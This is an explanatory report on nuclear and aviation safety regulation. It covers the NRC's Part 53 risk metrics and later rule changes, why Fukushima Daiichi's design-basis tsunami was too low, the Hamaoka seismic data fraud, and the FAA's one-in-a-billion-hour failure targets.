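
Before Part 53, measures of overall risk could inform the NRC's decisions but were not formally required, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* now requires applicants to calculate "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the risk of the plant as a whole, and to show that they satisfy objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The section does not specify those objectives.

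The 1986 health objectives remain one acceptable way to comply, and applicants may propose others. The NRC says core damage frequency might not work for every reactor, because "core damage" may have no clear meaning in some designs, such as molten salt reactors.

Commenters criticized the provision for different reasons. One wanted the health objectives written into the rule, arguing that human health should come before efficiency. Another wanted to drop them for plants whose worst accidents would give a person at the site boundary a radiation dose of less than 1 rem. Industry groups wanted to replace the requirement with a broader safety assessment. UCS called the provision subjective and said it would make ensuring that new reactors were as safe as existing ones harder.

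The NRC replied that the requirement was clear enough to ensure comparable safety, and that no single rule determines whether a plant is "safe enough". This reply is consistent with the agency's long-standing practice, but it does not fully answer UCS. Under the emergency cooling rule, applicants and the public know the temperature limit before the calculation starts. Part 53 lets applicants argue for their own measure and limit, and outsiders can judge the result only by following each case. The NRC says it plans to issue more guidance.

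Like UCS, the Breakthrough Institute complains that the rule does not clearly define "safe enough", but it wants more predictability for developers, while UCS wants stronger protection. The Institute expects most applicants to use the established benchmarks to reduce the risk of rejection. If so, the benchmarks will become an unwritten standard. It also thinks the rule's limits on relying on any single feature may force designers to add layers that barely reduce risk. A defender of defence in depth would answer that the extra layers protect against errors in the analysis that makes them look unnecessary.

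The NRC does set a dose value for design-basis accidents, 25 rem. A commenter objected that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends evacuation or sheltering at projected doses of 1 to 5 rem over four days. The NRC replied that 25 rem is a reference value for designing equipment, consistent with its other rules, and not an acceptable dose for the public. This distinction is fair, because designers must assume a bad accident to find out whether the equipment is good enough. But meeting the reference value does not show that an accident would be harmless to people living near the plant.

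Supporters of Part 53 mostly stress speed. In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the older rules date from a time when regulators knew less and had weaker analytical tools. Another NRC official predicted that the agency would approve designs in 18 months or less and that the cost of an application could fall by half or more. Under Part 53, an applicant does not have to fit a novel design into rules written for a different reactor, but it must defend a whole safety argument of its own, and reviewers have few precedents for judging it.

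### Rules after Part 53

The NRC has since proposed extending risk-based thinking to its older rules. In a May 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the agency to revise its regulations and adopt thresholds that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The AEC had used "credible" in the 1960s without attaching a number to it. The overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would add definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events to the older rules, and a draft guide would set the thresholds for sorting events into the two categories.

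The proposal would also let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without seeking an exemption, and remove the specific requirement to analyse the ejection of a control rod. Applicants could propose a different accident to test control of the chain reaction. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion before discounting.

A less conspicuous change is to the rule on when owners may alter their plants without the NRC's prior approval. Owners could use PRA results to show that an alteration does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in how often accidents or malfunctions occur. The gap that Lochbaum found would matter more here than under Regulatory Guide 1.174, where owners request approval and the NRC can check their estimates before the change happens. Under the proposed rule, an owner's estimate could affect whether the NRC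 reviews the change beforehand.

Other measures affect how much independent review a design receives. In May 2026 the NRC proposed separate licensing rules for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. Attorneys general from nine states and the District of Columbia submitted comments on the proposal (State Attorneys General, 2026). In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including UCS, feared weaker civilian oversight and lower safety standards. The NRC replied that it would still conduct independent reviews and hold applicants to the same requirements.

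Reviewers need more experience to do those reviews thoroughly when each applicant brings its own list of accidents. But the NRC has been losing staff faster than usual, FedScoop also reports. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost very senior, experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had pressed the AEC about the China syndrome in 1966, would also have a smaller role. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published in November would limit the committee to reviews that the law requires and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The commissioners could still ask the committee for other studies, but it would lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule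 and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

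## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: when the design-basis flood was too low

The regulators who wrote the American blackout rule of 1988, and similar rules elsewhere, assumed that a plant without AC power would still have its batteries, which run instruments and valves. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out both at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The fuel melted in all three reactors that were running that day.

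The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a tsunami 3.1 m high. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by about 180 experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the height of the tsunami as 13.1 m and the highest level the water reached on the site as 15.5 m. TEPCO measured these heights from a reference mark at Onahama Port, about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

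### A wave from Chile

TEPCO chose the site in the early 1960s, when the ground there stood 30 to 35 m above sea level. It dug away more than 20 m of soil and rock and put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 m and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 m. The seawater cooling pumps stood at only 4 m. Lower ground made it cheaper to pump the water, and the digging also exposed rock firm enough to carry the reactor buildings. The IAEA concluded that TEPCO chose the lower ground level mainly because of the cost of cooling water, assuming that floods would not reach that height.

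That assumption came from the tide gauge at Onahama, 50 km to the south. In 1960 the largest earthquake ever recorded, of magnitude 9.5, struck Chile and sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The water at Onahama rose to 3.122 m, and TEPCO adopted that figure as the design height. It left almost 7 m to spare at the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 but less than 1 m at the seawater pumps.

No great earthquake was on record for the sea floor directly off Fukushima, and recorded tsunamis there were only a few metres high. Farther north, waves had reached about 38 m. TEPCO and its regulators took the lack of a recorded great earthquake as a sign that this area was safe.

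Common practice abroad in the 1960s and 1970s was more cautious. Analysts there also started from historical records, but they then assumed an earthquake larger than any on record, at the closest point to the plant. Where local records were thin, they could use records from similar regions. Fukushima faces the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, and other subduction zones around the Pacific had produced the Chilean earthquake in 1960 and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964. The IAEA argues that an analyst could therefore have postulated a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan. TEPCO used the Chilean earthquake only as a distant source of tsunami waves.

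### What a short record can contain

TEPCO's earthquake study for the site covered about 400 years, starting with an event in 1611. Regulators usually want protection against natural events that occur about once in 10,000 years. The formula for a clean operating record also applies to floods. If a flood of a given size occurs every *T* years on average, the probability that a record of *L* years contains none is e^(−L/T).

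| Average interval between floods of this size | Chance that a 400-year record contains none | Chance of at least one in 40 years of operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 67% | 4% |
| 10,000 years | 96% | 0.4% |

A 400-year record will probably miss the thousand-year flood and almost certainly miss the ten-thousand-year one. The highest flood in the record is therefore a poor guide to the highest flood possible, and collecting data on the same few centuries more carefully does not help.

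The record can still give a rough idea of the danger. Suppose a company builds a plant to withstand exactly the highest flood in 400 years and then runs it for 40. If the highest flood is equally likely to fall in any of those 440 years, the chance that it falls in the last 40 is 40 in 440, or about 9%. That is roughly one in 440 for each year, more than 20 times the IAEA's target of 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage at existing plants. The calculation is crude, because great earthquakes on one fault do not occur quite at random, but it shows how much safety depends on the margin that designers add. At Fukushima, the designers added no margin to the flood itself.

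### The cliff edge

Engineers speak of a cliff edge when a small increase in some condition turns a safe plant into a badly damaged one. Earthquake shaking usually has no cliff edge. On 11 March the shaking at Units 2, 3 and 5 exceeded even the revised design values by 15% to 26% in one direction. The reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. The IAEA found that the earthquake had not broken a pipe or disabled generators in Unit 1, two possibilities raised by the commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident. Japanese rules required the buildings to withstand more than three times the static load in the ordinary building code, which gave them extra strength.

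A flood is different, because a pump room stays dry until water gets over the doorstep. The earthquake had already cut every power line to the plant. The plant had seven lines on paper, but six led to the same substation and some shared pylons. Twelve emergency diesel generators started as designed, and a thirteenth was out of service for inspection. The flood left only one generator working, at Unit 6, which was on the ground floor of a separate building and cooled by air instead of seawater.

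TEPCO had installed that generator and two similar ones in the 1990s as extra protection against severe accidents. The other two, which served Units 2 and 4, also stayed dry, but they were useless because the switchboards that carried their power were in a basement that flooded. Units 1 to 4 had plenty of spare generators, but all of them depended on equipment below the flood level. The plant's analysts had not considered common-cause failure on this scale.

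When Units 1 and 2 then lost their batteries, some safety features hindered the operators. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which could have removed decay heat without power for about ten hours. Its valves were designed to close if their control circuits lost power, because sealing the containment was the priority in the accidents on the licensing list. The operators had also just shut some of the valves to slow the cooling. They could no longer reopen the valves or see their position, and staff in the emergency centre believed the condenser was still running.

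At Unit 2, a steam-driven pump kept injecting water without any control for about three days. Unit 3's batteries lasted about two days. Staff tried to cool the reactors with fire engines, but these could not pump water in until the pressure was lowered, and the valves for lowering it needed electricity and compressed air. The damaged fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also leaked through shared systems into Unit 4 and exploded there, although workers had already removed all the fuel from Unit 4's reactor.

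The plant had a smaller flood in 1991, when a corroded pipe in the Unit 1 turbine building leaked seawater at 20 cubic metres an hour and the water entered a generator room through the door and cable openings. The IAEA thinks this event alone should have led to an assessment of what a flood in the basement would do.

### The estimates go up

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. An analyst varied the position, depth and angle of a fixed set of earthquake sources in a computer model and used the highest resulting wave. Using this method, TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got 5.7 m. In 2009 better data on the seabed and tides raised the figure to 6.1 m. Both estimates were far above 3.1 m but well below the main buildings.

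The standard set of sources came from historical tsunamis, so it included no great earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. But in its 2002 long-term assessment, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. The assessment included no wave model, so in 2008 TEPCO took one from an 1896 earthquake farther north and applied it to the sea off Fukushima. TEPCO calculated that the water would reach up to 10.2 m in front of the reactors, 13.7 m at the northern end of the site and 15.7 m at the southern end.

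Geologists had meanwhile been studying sand that a tsunami left on the coast in the year 869. A study published in 2001 concluded that such waves struck the Sendai plain, north of the plant, every 800 to 1,100 years. More than 1,100 years had already passed since 869. TEPCO simulated the 869 tsunami too, using a source model that other researchers had proposed in 2008. It also dug for deposits at five places along the coast and found tsunami sand only at the two northernmost.

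| Date | Earthquake assumed | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | Chile, 1960, as measured at Onahama | 3.1 m | Used it as the design height |
| 2002 | JSCE's standard sources | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | An 1896-type earthquake moved to the sea off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the reactors, 15.7 m at the southern end | Sought more study |
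| 2008–09 | The year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m at the reactors, main ground dry | Sought more study |
| 2009 | JSCE's standard sources, newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The tsunami that came | 13.1 m, with water up to 15.5 m on the site | |

The calculations of 5.7 m and 15.7 m used the same method, but only the second included an earthquake off Fukushima.

### What TEPCO and the regulator did

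TEPCO called the higher results trial calculations and did not act on them. In 2009 the electricity companies asked JSCE to review the choice of earthquake sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal working group on tsunami measures. It took no interim precautions while the reviews went on. The IAEA lists TEPCO's reasons: no great earthquake off Fukushima was on record, every Japanese utility used the JSCE method, other public bodies had left the same source out of their own plans, and the evidence on the 869 tsunami needed more work.

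The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did even less. It knew that the new tsunami estimates existed but never asked for them, and TEPCO never formally submitted them. In 2006, prompted by new guidelines, NISA ordered a review of earthquake safety at every plant, but TEPCO did not plan to finish the tsunami part for Fukushima Daiichi until 2016. Japanese law did not require owners to reassess a site when new evidence appeared, and NISA had no power to change a plant's design basis. On the day of the accident, the official design height was still 3.1 m.

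Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent investigation commission, known as NAIIC, which concluded in its 2012 report that the accident was man-made. The commission said that regulators and TEPCO's managers "deliberately postponed decisions" or made ones that suited themselves, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). It blamed collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO, and traced the causes to organisations and rules rather than the competence of individuals, according to the part of the executive summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*.

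The IAEA's experts, who said they were not assigning responsibility, put more weight on the method. They attributed the underestimate mainly to treating a few hundred years of Japanese historical records as if they were complete. The two explanations are compatible. A method that ignores unrecorded earthquakes gives a company a respectable reason to avoid an expensive upgrade, and the company can keep using that reason more easily if the regulator never asks for the results.

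### The case that nobody could have known

TEPCO's former executives argued that the warnings were too weak to act on, and Japanese courts have largely accepted this. In 2022, however, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen ($90 billion) in a suit brought by shareholders, who said the company should have put emergency power on higher ground. The executives replied that the risks were unpredictable and the studies not credible (Taipei Times, 2025). The Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment on 6 June 2025, holding that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures (*Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, Associated Press report republished by MarketBeat, 2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

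Other cases had similar outcomes. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* reports that an appeal court upheld the 2019 acquittal of three former executives on criminal negligence charges. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to the disaster's victims, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power.

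The executives had support for their position before the accident. In 2007 the government's own disaster council considered the 2002 assessment and declined to plan for a great earthquake off Fukushima, because it was unclear whether one could occur where none had been recorded. Most Japanese earthquake scientists thought the trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. The 2011 earthquake was also so large that waves from different parts of the rupture reached Fukushima Daiichi almost in step, which made the tsunami higher there. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 10 km away, the waves did not coincide, and the tsunami was about 4 m lower.

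But foreseeing the flood did not require foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. TEPCO's trial calculation assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8 and still gave a water height of 15.7 m at one end of the site. The courts also had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to hold executives liable for not acting. A safety engineer can act on much weaker evidence when a precaution, such as moving a switchboard upstairs or fitting a watertight door, costs little compared with the accident.

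### Whether a PRA would have done better

Fukushima Daiichi had a PRA for each reactor. The one for Unit 1, reported in November 2010, put the core damage frequency at 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about one accident in 26 million years. The figures for Units 2 to 4 were between 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

These numbers covered only accidents that began with faults inside the plant. They left out earthquakes, tsunamis, fires, internal floods and any event that struck more than one reactor. The loss of all alternating current contributed just 6% of the total at Unit 1. The analysts had assumed a 95% chance that outside power would return within 30 minutes, and that a reactor without power could draw electricity from the one next to it. Both assumptions are sensible for a fault in one building, but a tsunami invalidates both at once.

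The IAEA points out that the plant's PRA results were at least 100 times lower than those for similar reactors elsewhere, which should have prompted someone to check them. Instead, they added to confidence in the plant. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had already decided in 1992 that the risk from reactors was low enough and that preparation for severe accidents could remain voluntary. A PRA that leaves out the main danger can be worse than none, because people may take its low risk estimate as evidence that the plant is safe.

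To include tsunamis, an analyst needs a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency *H(h)* with which water exceeds each height *h*. The analyst combines it with the chance that water of that height damages the core. At a cliff edge this second step is simple. If the plant is safe while the water stays below the ground level *g*, and loses its core whenever the water rises above it, then:

core damage frequency from tsunamis = H(g)

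TEPCO had an estimate of *H* at 10 m, which it presented at a nuclear engineering conference in July 2006. Using an early probabilistic method that JSCE was developing, it estimated that a tsunami higher than 10 m would strike the site with a frequency between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year. TEPCO treated this as a test of the method, not as the real frequency. Yet even the lower end is about 25 times the core damage frequency that it reported for Unit 1 four years later, and the upper end is about 250 times.

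Adding that estimate to the PRA would have made tsunamis the top-ranked risk. It might not have forced anyone to act, because 10⁻⁵ a year still meets the IAEA's target of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of ten. A manager could have pointed to the target and kept studying the problem.

The IAEA is more confident. It says that a basic tsunami PRA would have shown a core damage frequency above the target, and it cites the study that put great tsunamis on that coast 800 to 1,100 years apart, a frequency of about 10⁻³ a year. But TEPCO's own simulation of the year 869 wave left the main ground dry, so the IAEA's argument holds only if the simulation was too low or if flooding the seawater pumps would have been enough to melt a core. The second is plausible, since the pumps cooled most of the emergency generators and carried away the reactors' heat. American industry reviewers, whom the IAEA cites, reported another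 TEPCO estimate from 2006, which put the chance of a tsunami above 6 m at less than 1% in the next 50 years. That allows a frequency of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, twice the target, at about the height to which TEPCO had protected the pumps.

So the answer would have depended on which earthquakes the analyst thought possible, just as it did in the deterministic calculation. PRA has the advantage of letting the analyst give a disputed idea partial weight, whereas JSCE's method had to either include an earthquake off Fukushima or leave it out. An unlikely possibility can dominate the risk, as with the hidden corrosion at Davis-Besse. To use made-up numbers, if there is a one-in-ten chance that such earthquakes exist and flood the plant once every 1,000 years on average, they add 10⁻⁴ a year to the estimated risk, which equals the IAEA's target for all kinds of accident combined.

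The other half of the analysis, working out what a flood would do to the plant, did not depend on seismology. Anyone who assumed water on the 10 m ground and followed it through the doors would have found generators, batteries and switchboards in the basements. A PRA would have reached this result by modelling what happens after the flood. A deterministic analysis of an accident beyond the design basis would have too, but Japanese rules did not require one.

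### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant is about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi and also faces the trench. In 1970, after a literature search, the company adopted a tsunami height of only 2 to 3 m for the first reactor, slightly lower than TEPCO's, but it built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 m. Simulations raised the estimate to 9.1 m in 1987 and 13.6 m in 2002. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 m at Onagawa, and the reactors shut down safely.

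Onagawa is the best evidence that a better outcome was possible with the knowledge of the time. Its first tsunami estimate was no better than Fukushima's, but Tohoku Electric built the plant on ground high enough to allow for an error of more than 10 m. There was more reason to be careful at Onagawa, where narrow V-shaped inlets pile up the water and the region had a long history of high waves, whereas the shore at Fukushima is straight. In the end, the margin was only about a metre.

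A modest response to a disputed estimate helped protect Tokai Daini, a plant south of Fukushima. The JSCE method gave a tsunami of 4.9 m there in 2002. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published its own scenario for disaster planning, which raised the estimate to 5.7 m, and the plant's owner built a higher wall around the seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 m there, above the first estimate and below the second, and the plant shut down safely. TEPCO also checked Fukushima Daiichi against the prefectures' scenarios in 2007. They gave about 5 m, less than the plant's existing estimate of 5.7 m, so TEPCO changed nothing.

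### New rules in Japan and the United States

Japan replaced NISA in 2012 with a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which can require owners to upgrade existing plants when the rules change. Stricter rules followed in July 2013, and reactors must pass a review against them before they restart. For each plant, the owner must justify a design-basis tsunami and a design-basis ground motion, which is the strongest shaking the plant must withstand.

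Until 2006, Japanese analysts had to look back at most 50,000 years when deciding whether a fault was active. The 2006 guidelines extended this period to 120,000 to 130,000 years, and the 2013 rules extended it to 400,000 years where the geology does not allow more recent dating. Faults that were not considered active when companies chose their sites may now count against those sites. The approach remains mostly deterministic because Japanese rules do not support a probabilistic analysis of whether a fault would shift the ground under a plant, so the NRA has to decide yes or no.

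The American response relied less on predicting the flood's height correctly. An NRC task force reviewed the accident, and in 2012 the agency ordered owners to keep portable pumps and generators to cool the core if a disaster disabled the installed equipment. It also told them to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods. Portable equipment is useful whichever disaster caused the damage, and the IAEA thinks that storing some away from the reactors would have removed the cliff edge at Fukushima.

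It still needs somewhere to connect and people who can reach it. TEPCO had fitted connections for fire engines at Fukushima Daiichi after an earthquake damaged its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. Staff eventually used them to inject water, but only after the pressure in the reactors had fallen, and by then the fuel was badly damaged.

### Hamaoka, 2026

Japan's new system relies on plant owners to report their hazard calculations honestly. Chubu Electric Power Company's Hamaoka plant stands above the expected source of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. Chubu Electric applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015, and the NRA approved the plant's design-basis ground motion in September 2023. The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* gives the figure as 1,200 gal, a little more than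 the acceleration due to gravity.

In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that Chubu Electric might have used data different from what it had presented. The company admitted misconduct that December. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers reported that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

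Chubu Electric told regulators that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". In fact its staff first picked the wave they wanted, then chose the other 19 to make it look average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that simulations run without this selection range from 800 to 1,600 gal and average 1,200. An employee who wants 1,000 can choose 19 others that scatter evenly around 1,000. Every wave in the set is a genuine simulation, and a reviewer who checks the average will find nothing wrong.

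World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the committee found workers felt under pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. The company withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, had suggested in January that the work was so specialised that nobody else in the company could check it (The Japan News, *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026). The company's next step, reported in late November, was to submit an improvement plan (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

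Fraud of this kind would damage a PRA as much as a deterministic review, because both need the same simulations. A probabilistic analysis that used the full spread of waves would not depend on a single representative one, but staff who can choose 19 waves to make one look representative can also choose a favorable spread. The NRA had reviewed the ground motion for years and approved it, and it learned of the manipulation from someone outside the review.

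## One in a billion flight hours: numerical failure targets for airliners

American reactor rules originally had no numerical targets, and regulators added them slowly. Aviation regulators have set a numerical target for each grade of system failure since the 1980s. For the worst grade, the target is one failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules, which covers equipment and systems on large aircraft, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides the figure of one in a billion flight hours in guidance, currently the advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule, and manufacturers may propose others.

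### Where the number came from

British regulators worked out the number from their standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Accidents caused by systems should therefore total less than one in 10 million hours:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

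At first they limited only this total. To check it, a manufacturer had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. The regulators came to see this as onerous and somewhat impractical, so in their general requirements for aircraft they assumed that no aircraft has more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each one an equal share of the total. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all engine power, whatever its cause.

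10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This makes the work much easier to divide, because the engineers who design the brakes can check their own share without knowing what the autopilot team has found. The AEC staff's informal goal for reactors likewise gave each scenario its own, smaller limit.

However, a manufacturer can meet the limit for each failure condition and still exceed the total allowed. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the 10⁻⁷ total. The inputs were also rough, since the accident rate came from the 1960s and the figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole, which includes deterministic rules as well as numerical targets, but it cannot show whether 100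 was the right divisor.

The limit also looks stricter than it is because it is stated per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the 10⁻⁷ limit would have a catastrophic system failure about 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 3,300 years. This rate is three times the IAEA's core damage target for existing reactors.

The FAA set the basic safety criteria of section 25.1309 in 1970 and added probabilities in a circular of September 1982. By then aircraft had many more functions whose loss would be catastrophic, and the agency wanted to make sure the added functions did not make accidents more likely. It revised the circular in June 1988 to match European practice, but left out "hazardous", one of the four British grades of severity. Manufacturers used that grade anyway, and the FAA put it into the rule in August 2024.

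### The scale of severity

The limits require worse failures to be rarer. The last column of the table applies the limits to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total.

| Grade | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Expected failures in the fleet's life, at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment screen | None | |
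| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | 60,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 600 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 |

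The limit for minor failures is only a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to calculate anything. The FAA also defines the limits for the other grades in words. A hazardous failure may happen a few times over the combined life of all aircraft of a type, and a catastrophic one should not happen at all.

The verbal definition and the numerical limit agree for a fleet of this size, but not for a much larger one. With 10,000 aircraft, a single failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about a 45% chance of happening at least once. Even in the smaller fleet, 100 such conditions would cause about six catastrophes on average. Manufacturers therefore also have to provide convincing evidence that the failure will not happen in service, and the FAA does not accept the calculation alone if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

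How a manufacturer grades a failure matters because moving it from catastrophic to hazardous makes the limit 100 times looser, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic, but the FAA refused because this would depart from long-standing practice and European guidance. The FAA had also proposed a note defining the "small number" of deaths in a hazardous failure as one, and dropped it after manufacturers objected. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that published the new rule, says that manufacturers have judged what counts as a small number differently depending on the size of the aircraft, the number of people on board and the size of the fleet, and may continue to do so.

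### How an assessment works

Suppose an aircraft has three computers that move its elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. The numbers in this example are made up.

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, listing everything the aircraft and its systems must do and working out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Engineers do this early, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system, because the results determine how much redundancy the design needs. For example, they find that losing control of the elevator is catastrophic, while losing one computer out of three is minor. They also have to consider combinations, since several failures that are minor separately can be catastrophic together.

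Next the engineers divide the allowed failure rate among the systems. Loss of the elevator may occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, from all causes combined. They might allot half of this to the computers and half to the hydraulic system that supplies the force.

They then test the design against the budget, usually with a fault tree like those in the Reactor Safety Study. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹², which is 1/500 of the computers' share of the budget. They also work in the other direction, taking one part at a time and asking what its failure would do.

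This is the kind of multiplication that misled General Electric about failed reactor shutdowns, so the engineers must also check that the failures really are independent. The FAA describes three kinds of check:

- In each part of the aircraft, engineers look for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
- They consider outside events that could disable several systems, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a lightning strike.
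- They look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

When the design is final, the manufacturer repeats the analysis on the real systems and on the whole aircraft. The results can become obligations for whoever operates the aircraft, including emergency procedures and inspections.

The depth of the analysis depends on the severity of the failure. For a major failure, a comparison with a similar system that has a good record is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic failures usually need a detailed quantitative analysis, although engineers may rely on judgment alone if the system is simple and conventional.

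Some of the calculation rules prevent averages that make a design look safer than it is. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a 6 × 10⁻⁹ chance of happening on each 12-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would pass. The FAA makes the manufacturer divide by one hour instead, so the result is 6 × 10⁻⁹ and the design fails.

Other inputs leave the analyst more choice. The circular lists standard probabilities for events such as strong winds, which manufacturers may use without further justification. For flight conditions that require a stall warning (an alert that the wings are about to lose lift), it gives an older figure of one in 100 flights and a figure from a more recent Dutch study of four in a million, which is 2,500 times lower. An analyst who multiplies the chance that the crew needs the warning by the chance that it is broken will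 get very different answers depending on which figure they use.

The safety analysis mostly does not assign probabilities to pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate how often crews make mistakes. Instead, the manufacturer must check that pilots will recognise the problem and have a reasonable chance of responding correctly in time. Pilots and human factors specialists help with this check, which includes simulator tests if necessary. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. Reactor analysts do put probabilities on human error, although Three Mile Island showed that this is difficult. Assuming a correct response effectively sets the probability of crew error to zero, so the analysis depends heavily on how well the manufacturer checks that assumption.

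### No single failure may be catastrophic

The elevator design passes the calculation easily. Now suppose that one fan cools all three computers, and that all three will overheat if it stops. The fan fails once in 10 billion hours, so it adds a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the limit. The design still breaks the rule, which also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition. A more reliable fan would not fix this, so the manufacturer has to add another fan or cool the computers separately.

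The deterministic rule against catastrophic single failures is older than the numerical targets. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". The British standard for Concorde was meant to rule out such failures whatever their likelihood, so it gave no figure for an individual catastrophic failure. The 10⁻⁹ target applies only to the combinations of failures that remain after a design meets this rule.

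The rule disappeared from section 25.1309 by accident in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it, and the FAA restored it in 2024.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent of each other, which makes the rule stricter than it first appears. The manufacturer has to prove independence, rather than the regulator having to prove a link. A rule like this would have settled much of the AEC's dispute with reactor manufacturers over failed shutdowns, because the manufacturers would have had to show that no defect could disable all the safeguards at once.

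There are exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but it may not use probabilities to argue this. Separate rules cover some failures that designers cannot easily guard against by duplicating parts, such as an engine disc breaking apart and throwing out fragments.

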